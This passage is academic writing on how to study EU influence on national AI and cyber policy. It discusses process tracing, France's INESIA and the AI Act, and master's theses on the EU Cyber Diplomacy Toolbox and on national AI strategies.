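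Tonra also warns that a careless study can end up claiming that Europeanisation causes Europeanisation, because some authors use the word for the cause of national change and others for the growing coordination they want to explain. The word's popularity has probably made this problem worse. Tonra's Google Scholar search found just over 200 publications linking it to foreign policy in 2000 and more than 1,800 in 2013.

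Simon Bulmer and Martin Burch, whom Tonra quotes, offer a partial defence. They doubt that simple cause and effect can capture a relationship in which states and EU policy shape each other. This is a fair description of the Council, where the same officials write a text and later apply it. But even when influence runs both ways, a claim that the EU changed a government's policy needs evidence that the EU influenced that government.

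A better reply is process tracing, where a researcher reconstructs one decision step by step and checks whether each step left the evidence the explanation requires. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes several kinds of test. An explanation fails a "hoop test" if something it requires turns out to be false. It passes a "smoking-gun test" if the researcher finds evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation.

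The claim that the AI Act led France to create INESIA requires the Act to have come first. It did, entering into force in August 2024, before France announced the institute in January 2025. Passing this hoop test proves little, because imitation or prestige would explain the timing equally well. Britain already had its institute by then, and France was about to host the AI summit in Paris. A smoking gun would be an internal note in which officials proposed INESIA because France needed its own experts to deal with the AI Office, but no such note is public.

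Finland's study of the Dutch concerns about Article 75 is an easier case for crossloading. A researcher would need to know Finland's position before Finnish officials read the concerns, whether that position changed afterwards, and whether the officials had already heard the same arguments from their own police. Officials could answer these questions in interviews, though people often remember their decisions as more independent than they were.

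Process tracing explains single decisions well, but it is slow, and one French or Finnish case provides little evidence about the other 26 states. It works best alongside a broader comparison that shows which cases are typical.

### What studies of AI and cyber diplomacy find

Existing studies answer only part of the question. Vanhoonacker and colleagues use EU documents and interviews with officials and industry experts to explain how the EU arrived at its rules, but they say little about how those rules changed the member states. Coletti and colleagues state that the Commission has actively influenced national AI policies since 2018, under the label "AI Made in Europe". But a Commission document announcing a common approach does not show that Poland or Greece adopted it.

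The closest study of member states' conduct concerns cyberattacks. *The Role of Member States in Influencing the EU Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (Mentz, 2026) examines a set of EU responses to such attacks, from diplomatic protests to sanctions. The thesis collects governments' 2017–2025 statements from two news services and Council documents. It codes them for uploading, crossloading, support for more EU action, a preference for national autonomy, and spillover, where cooperation in one field creates demand for it in another.

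Mentz finds that support for EU action prevails overall. Governments promote their national priorities but avoid difficult issues. Mentz was surprised that some governments that usually favour EU action occasionally insist on their sovereignty. The Netherlands took a similar position on the AI Act, wanting the AI Office to be able to impose heavy fines but policing and courts to stay under national control.

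The toolbox is also a good example of successful uploading. According to work cited by Mentz, it originated in a Dutch non-paper of 2016, when the Netherlands held the Council presidency. The EU launched the toolbox in 2017 and first used it in 2020, and by 2025 its sanctions list included four organisations and fourteen people. Hungary did not have the presidency to help it promote its own non-paper in 2026, and its idea would have required governments and developers to give up much more control.

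Mentz's work is a master's thesis, so it has not gone through the outside review that a journal article normally does. It also relies on public statements, which show what governments wanted others to hear, a limit that any study of this kind would share. Mentz counts five statements in favour of EU action that Estonia made alone and 18 that it made with other states. Reporting these separately is sensible, because a government may sign a joint text for the sake of its partners.

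The toolbox is also a foreign policy instrument, whereas the AI Act is based on market law. Mentz's results are therefore a better guide to how governments might handle an attack by an AI system than to how they will treat the Commission's supervision of developers.

Haziyev's master's thesis on the AI Act is in effect a study of uploading, although it uses other theories. It names France's centralised state and Germany's federal system and coordinated economy among the national institutions behind the two countries' positions. The analysis ends with the Act's adoption in 2024, so it cannot show whether either country changed afterwards.

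Maurer's *Europe's digital transition* outlines a design that would come closer. She plans to compare the AI approaches in the national digital strategies of all 27 states and examine how they interacted with the Commission's plans. Her abstract reports no results. For frontier models, the comparison would need strategies from before and after August 2025, when the duties for developers began to apply. It would be more convincing if it included Norway and Britain.
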